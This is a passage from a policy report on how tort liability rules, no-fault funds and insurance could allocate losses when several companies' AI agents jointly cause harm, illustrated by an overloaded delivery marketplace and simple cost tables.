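| **Strongest claim against it** | Careless software | Missing safeguards | Unsafe default settings | A known danger left in the standard |

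Profit is the least reliable of the four. It helped investors show that Nasdaq had been acting as a business, but a free service can be just as dangerous as a paid one. The ability to prevent harm matters more in a negligence case, but does not create a duty by itself.

The kind of knowledge required depends on the claim. Someone who accuses an operator of helping a fraudster must usually prove actual knowledge of the fraud. In an ordinary negligence claim, a foreseeable danger can be enough, and the delivery marketplace's operator could see demand growing.

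A library developer's liability depends largely on the library's default settings. If the default is to retry failed requests immediately and without limit, thousands of agents may retry that way because their owners never looked at the setting. The firms that installed the library still share the fault, but the developer could have prevented the problem with less effort than all of them together. The developer's best defence is that the default was safe and the firm deliberately turned it off.

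If the seven delivery firms had booked vans directly from hauliers through an open protocol, nobody could have imposed a cap of 14 requests a second on all of them. But the protocol's publisher could have defined a message telling an agent to slow down, like the standard "too many requests" reply that the web's protocol has had since 2012. A publisher that left out such a message after learning of repeated overloads might be liable in a state that followed *Snyder*. If the message existed and the agents ignored it, the delivery firms would be the obvious defendants.

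## How different liability rules would change behaviour

Courts decide who must pay after a loss, while economists are more interested in how the prospect of paying changes what people do beforehand. By the economists' standard, a good rule leads each party to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no others. Victims care more about being compensated, and some rules do well by one standard and badly by the other.

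### Liability for the cheapest avoider

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge, gave the best-known answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), where he argued that the party that could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost should bear the loss. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* credits the book with giving tort scholars the language they now use to argue.

Placing liability on the party that can most easily prevent the harm works best when one precaution is enough. If two barges are about to collide, only one has to change course. Placing liability on the barge that can turn more easily prevents the accident without wasting effort on a second manoeuvre. The delivery marketplace looks similar, because the operator could have set a cap by itself, whereas seven rival firms would have had to find one another, agree on limits and trust one another to keep them.

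Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, found a weakness in holding the cheapest avoider liable. Parties often do not know each other's costs, so neither can predict which of them a court will pick. Each party's care also protects the other from liability, which tempts both to wait. The result is too little care, a "tragedy of common safety". A fine for lacking a safeguard avoids this problem if it applies whether or not an accident happens, because neither party can escape it by relying on the other. But Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa assume an ideal regulator that industry has not captured, and a fine does not compensate victims.

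Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the test tends to pick the wrong party when AI is involved. The doctor, driver or loan officer closest to the injury looks like the cheapest avoider but cannot control the risks built into the system. Segal would put liability on whoever can best observe and govern those risks at scale. This departs from Calabresi less than the title suggests, because someone who cannot control a risk is not its cheapest avoider under his test either. Segal's approach does help identify the right party in a shared system, where often only the operator can see the total load.

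A list of duties can still leave a gap. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a study of agents that act for people on other companies' platforms, assigns responsibility to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control each risk. Its suggested list makes an agent's provider responsible for ignoring a rate limit, but it does not expressly require a platform, such as the delivery marketplace, to set one.

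In many shared systems, more than one party should act to prevent harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party the liability rule leaves out will invest too little in preventing it. Making all of them pay a share of the damages could address this, but it causes a different problem.

### Why dividing a loss weakens everyone's incentive

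*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies people who produce something together when nobody can see how hard each one works. Let *x* be the team's output, *aᵢ* the effort of member *i*, *vᵢ*(*aᵢ*) the member's disutility from that effort, and *sᵢ*(*x*) the member's pay. The members' pay adds up to exactly *x*.

- The team does best if each member works until a little more effort would cost as much as it produces: ∂*x*/∂*aᵢ* = *vᵢ*′(*aᵢ*)
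- Each member stops when a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to that member's own pay: *sᵢ*′(*x*) × ∂*x*/∂*aᵢ* = *vᵢ*′(*aᵢ*)

The two conditions match only if *sᵢ*′(*x*) = 1, which means that the member keeps all of any extra output. But if pay adds up to output, the members' rates add up to 1, so two or more members cannot each have a rate of 1, and members have a reason to slack a little.

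When a team's output falls slightly, any member might be the cause, so everyone's pay must fall by enough to deter each of them. But total pay can fall only by the output lost, which is too little to deter them all. This argument covers only pay that changes smoothly with output. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof, which also covers pay that jumps at a threshold.

A party has a full incentive to take care only if it bears all of any increase in the loss. Two parties cannot both do that when their payments add up to the loss. If a system's operator and seven delivery firms split every loss evenly, each would gain only an eighth of what its own care saved.

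One solution is to drop the requirement that the members' payments add up to the value of what the team produces. In Border's example, every member gets a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls just short. Holmstrom has an outsider, such as the owner of a firm, run such a scheme and keep whatever the members do not receive.

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes a rule under which owners pay damages to the state instead of to each other. Suppose two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. If the owners compensate each other, each still bears $25,000, the same as with no liability. If each instead pays $25,000 to the state and also bears their own loss, each faces the full $50,000 cost of the accident. The drawback is that neither owner receives compensation from the other.

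The other solution is to base liability on conduct. Holmstrom's result applies when payments depend only on the outcome, so a court that can see who took care can do better.

### An operator and one participant

Suppose an operator and a participant can each spend 40 on care. These are the costs to everyone together, including the victim:

| Who takes care | Spending on care | Expected loss | Total cost |
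|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| One of them | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Both | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Each party's care costs 40 and prevents 60 of loss, so both should take it.

Under an **even split**, each party expects to pay 70 if neither spends on precautions. If one spends 40, its half of the loss falls to 40, but its total cost rises to 80. If the other party is already careful, spending 40 would save only 30. Neither therefore spends, and the total cost is 140.

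No other way of dividing the loss works either. For both parties to take care, neglecting it must add at least 40 to what each one pays, or 80 in total. But when one party neglects care, the loss rises by only 60. Fixed Shapley shares would fail for the same reason. If care cost each party only 25, an even split would work in this example, but when parties can adjust their care in small steps, they will always leave some worthwhile care undone.

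**Operator liability.** If the operator alone must pay for harm, it spends 40 on care to reduce its expected liability from 140 to 80. The participant is not liable and spends nothing, so the total is 120. If the operator can require care as a condition of access, both parties take care and the total falls to 100. A marketplace could, for instance, admit only agents that slow down when replies take longer. If the participant objected to the cost, the operator could cut the participant's fees by up to 60 and be no worse off than without the requirement.

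Under a **negligence** rule, only a party that failed to take care must pay, and two careless parties split the loss. If the other party is careful, neglecting care saves 40 but adds 80 in expected damages. If the other party is careless, taking care costs 40 but avoids a payment of 70. Both parties therefore take care, and the total cost is 100. The remaining loss of 20 falls on the victim because neither party was careless. The rule also depends on courts being able to tell who took care, which requires good records.

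| Rule | Who takes care | Total cost | Loss left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | Neither | 140 | 0 |
| Operator liability | Operator | 120 | 0 |
| Operator liability with conditions of access | Both | 100 | 0 |
| Negligence | Both | 100 | 20 |
| Each pays the full loss | Both | 100 | 0 |

The last rule adapts Shavell's idea to a case with an outside victim. One payment compensates the victim and the other goes to the state. The rule's weakness is that the operator and the participant would together pay twice the loss, which gives them a strong reason to hide the harm.

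### A presumption against the orchestrator's developer

Srinivasan suggests three ways to divide liability when agents from different companies work together: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. The developer could rebut the presumption.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) defends a similar presumption against AI developers in general. A victim would have to show that an agent caused the harm by departing from published reliability methods or the industry's best practice. The developer would then be liable unless it showed that it had met the standards or, where none existed, had put reasonable safeguards in place. Haykel argues that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply because they control the design and the safety measures.

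In the two-party example, the presumption works like a negligence rule in which the developer has to produce the evidence. This is useful because the developer usually has the records. But if the presumption replaces everyone else's liability, the other party has no reason to spend, and the victim bears an expected loss of 80 if the developer proves it was careful.

The presumption can also fall on the wrong company. In the heating case, the assistant's developer wrote neither definition of "minimum", and the delivery marketplace had no orchestrator. Haykel's version is also hard to apply to emergent harm, because a victim must first find a published practice that somebody ignored, and the industry has few settled standards.

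### Joint liability or separate shares

Joint and several liability, which Gabison and Xian favour when causes cannot be separated, has stronger support from economics. In *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), Kornhauser and Revesz imagine two firms that dump waste at one landfill, where each extra load does more damage than the last. Under a negligence rule with joint and several liability, both firms meet the standard of care, because if only one firm falls short, it must pay for all the extra damage.

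If each firm owes only its own share, that result may not hold. In the two-party example, suppose the operator is careful and the participant is not, and a court attributes 60% of the loss of 80 to the operator. The operator owes nothing because it was careful, and the participant owes only the remaining 40%, which is 32. That is less than the 40 it saved by not taking care, so it has no reason to take care.

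Under strict liability, firms dump too much waste whether or not they are jointly liable. When one firm, Column, adds waste, the total damages rise, and the other firm, Row, pays part of the increase through its share. Joint liability helps the victim collect but does not by itself give the firms the right incentive to limit dumping.

A party that pays more than its share can usually seek contribution from the others. Dillbary describes a related solution for cases where only one of two parties needed to take care. Both are liable to the victim, but once the victim is paid, the party that would have spent more to avoid the harm can recover the loss from the one that would have spent less.

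The main objection to joint liability is that some parties cannot pay. If Row has no assets, Column owes all the damages. This makes a rich Column more careful. But if the damages far exceed what Column owns, Column may also behave as if it had nothing to lose, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. Column might have stayed careful if it had owed only a smaller, separate share, so neither joint nor separate liability is always better. Insolvency is a realistic worry here because many small companies build agents. It is also hard to see why a firm with a minor role should pay for a bankrupt one.

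Joint liability can also make cases harder to settle. Suppose a victim claims $100 from two equally faulty defendants and has a 50% chance of winning against each. If each defendant is liable only for its own share, the expected recovery is $50. With joint liability, the victim can recover the full $100 by beating either defendant, so the expected recovery is $75 if the two outcomes are independent. Kornhauser and Revesz found that joint liability discourages settlement when the outcomes are independent, but can encourage it when the victim is likely to beat both defendants or neither. The seven delivery firms would be closer to the latter case, because they all did the same thing.

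Under proportional shares, the victim loses any share that belongs to a party that is bankrupt, unknown or not legally at fault, although supporters can fairly say that no company should pay for another's fault. Jurors may also assign a share to the AI itself, which has no money to pay it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, argues that the company deploying the AI could justifiably take over that share where strict product liability applies.

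The victim's own share of fault can matter even more. Haykel counts 33 US states where a victim recovers nothing once their fault reaches a threshold, which is 50% in 10 states and 51% in the other 23. Someone who lost $100,000 and was 50% at fault would get nothing in a state with the 50% threshold and $50,000 in a state with the 51% threshold. A user who gave an agent vague instructions could easily be near the threshold.

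### Strict operator liability

Segal's argument comes close to holding a marketplace's operator liable, because the operator can observe and govern the whole system. Mukherjee and Chang, who see unmoderated interaction as a design choice, also point to the operator. They do not go as far as strict liability, since a careful operator would have a defence.

Strict operator liability gives the victim one obvious defendant and removes the argument about fault. How well it works depends mostly on the operator's power over participants. A marketplace can test agents, limit their requests and expel them. A small operator that depends on one large customer may be unable to refuse that customer anything, in which case the total in the example stays at 120. An open protocol may have no operator to sue.

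An operator's liability can also be out of proportion to its business, as the UK panel feared about NATS. An operator that earns a small fee on each booking might close, or charge careful and careless firms alike to cover the risk.

### Immunity in return for audits

Some lawmakers have instead proposed limiting developers' liability. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to audit AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act, proposed the same year, offered developers immunity for errors in AI that licensed professionals use, if the developers published detailed documentation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* questions why juries should find dangers in products that expert regulators consider safe, and cites the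 weedkiller Roundup, over which lawsuits have cost its makers more than $10 billion.

An audit can be better than a lawsuit at getting precautions in place, because it happens before anyone is hurt. But private auditors need clients, so Haykel fears they would compete by being lenient. An audit can also become outdated within weeks as models change. If an auditor certifies an operator that spent nothing on care, the expected loss in the two-party example is 80 even when the participant is careful, and the victim has nobody to sue.

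Audits of single agents would miss harm that emerges only when agents interact. Haykel suggests capping the damages a certified developer owes instead of eliminating them, or granting immunity only from claims by customers who chose the product. The second idea is fairer because outsiders never agreed to the risk.

### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund collects money from an industry and pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Haykel points to the US vaccine injury programme, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Such a fund is attractive for emergent harm because victims need not identify a decisive agent or a careless company.

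Charging everyone a flat contribution creates poor incentives. In the two-party example, neither party would save anything by taking care, so the total cost would be 140, although the victim would be fully compensated. If joining were voluntary, the safest companies might leave to avoid subsidising the rest. Administrators also have little data on which to base contributions for AI agents.

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund suggests a better design. It pays when those responsible cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from them. A fund for AI agents could pay the victim at once and recover the money only from careless parties. Both parties in the example would then take care, and the fund would cover the 20 that a negligence rule leaves with the victim. The fund would still need records showing who had been careless.

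### A group of agents as one legal entity

Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents like a company, which avoids Holmstrom's problem from the outside. An entity that owned both sides of the two-party example would spend 80 on care to avoid a loss of 120.

The problem can return inside the entity if seven firms own it and split its losses, because each firm gains only part of what its own care saves. Holmstrom expected firms with a separate owner to do better than partnerships that share everything among their members, because an owner can impose penalties whose total differs from the loss.

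A bigger danger is that the entity could have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Its creators could give it a few thousand dollars, let it run a risky service and owe nothing more after an accident. Lawmakers would need to require enough capital or insurance, or make the owners liable for whatever the entity can't pay.

### What insurance adds

Insurance can pay a victim whose loss is larger than the liable company's assets, and it spreads the cost. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a 1944 opinion by Justice Roger Traynor of California, who argued that manufacturers can insure against injuries and pass the cost on to the public in their prices.

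Insurance can also weaken incentives to take care. If only the operator in the example is liable and its premium is the same whatever it does, it has no reason to spend 40 on safeguards. If the insurer charges 140 without safeguards and 80 with them, spending the 40 cuts the operator's premium by 60. An insurer that covered both parties would bear the whole loss and could require both to take care, which is the role Holmstrom gives to the outsider.

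*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of insurers improving safety. Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and later funded crash tests for cars. For AI agents, the paper proposes that insurers base prices on repeated technical tests, because past claims go out of date too quickly. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but the electrical and car examples are real precedents.

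### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works by pooling losses that happen at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, about 100 firms will claim in a typical year, for a total of about $10 million. The total will rarely exceed $13 million, so the insurer can set a premium and keep a modest reserve.

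Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone. The average cost is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $1 billion in a year when the model fails.

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover the worst shared failure. None of the 26 insurance products and exclusions they examined publicly offered cover for such a failure across many policyholders.

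Firms can reduce this risk by keeping a backup model from another supplier, but a backup helps less with emergent harm. The seven delivery firms could have used seven different models and still overloaded the marketplace together, and one insurer might have covered several of them. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide study multi-agent failures full-time, so insurers have little research to draw on.

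Leung and colleagues compare several ways to cover these losses. Firms in one industry could form a mutual, an insurer that its members own. Insurers could share their largest losses in a pool. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, earning interest but losing their money if a specified disaster occurs. Choosing the trigger for these bonds is difficult because an AI supplier's outage might cause huge losses one day and almost none the next.

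Some losses may be so large that only a government could cover them. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover AI catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly that construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until governments stepped in. Government support would prevent a similar disruption, but it could also encourage companies to take risks at taxpayers' expense. Companies should therefore have to pay a substantial first part of any loss.

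### What insurers cover and exclude in 2026

Most existing insurance policies do not mention AI agents. In March, such policies accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents, according to Trout and colleagues. This "silent" cover can help a victim, but it invites disputes, Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Cyber insurers are also unsure what counts as a hack now that agents can cause damage themselves, and *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes how they are adapting.

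Insurers are also removing cover. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other injuries from general liability policies. Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use these forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer Berkley has written an exclusion that it calls "absolute".

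Verisk's definition of generative AI includes systems trained on data that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A booking agent built on a language model would probably meet this definition, but a simple program with fixed rules would not. Two delivery firms could therefore send identical requests and find that only the one using the fixed-rule program had cover.

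Other policies may fill part of the gap. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may pay for lost business when a logistics platform fails. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November AI exclusions were spreading through professional as well as general liability policies, and that most customers had not checked theirs. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

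A small market sells cover specifically for AI:

| Insurer or seller | Main risks in its public materials |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than promised |
| Armilla | Model errors and agent failures |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Invented answers, copyright claims and leaked data |
| Coalition | The response to deepfakes |

The table is based on work by Leung and colleagues, who studied the coverage insurers advertise rather than the claims they have paid. Coverage limits are typically in the tens of millions of dollars, and some policies exclude large outages at the companies that supply the models. Trout and colleagues believe limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

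These exclusions affect how well any liability rule works. Suppose the delivery marketplace's operator is strictly liable for the $700,000 of spoiled food but has only $200,000 in assets and a policy that excludes AI. The owners would recover at most $200,000, and the operator would have little reason to prevent a loss larger than that. *Delegation Rights* suggests requiring high-risk agent providers to carry insurance or post a bond before operating. Extending that requirement to operators would help, but only if insurers would cover harm that many agents cause together.
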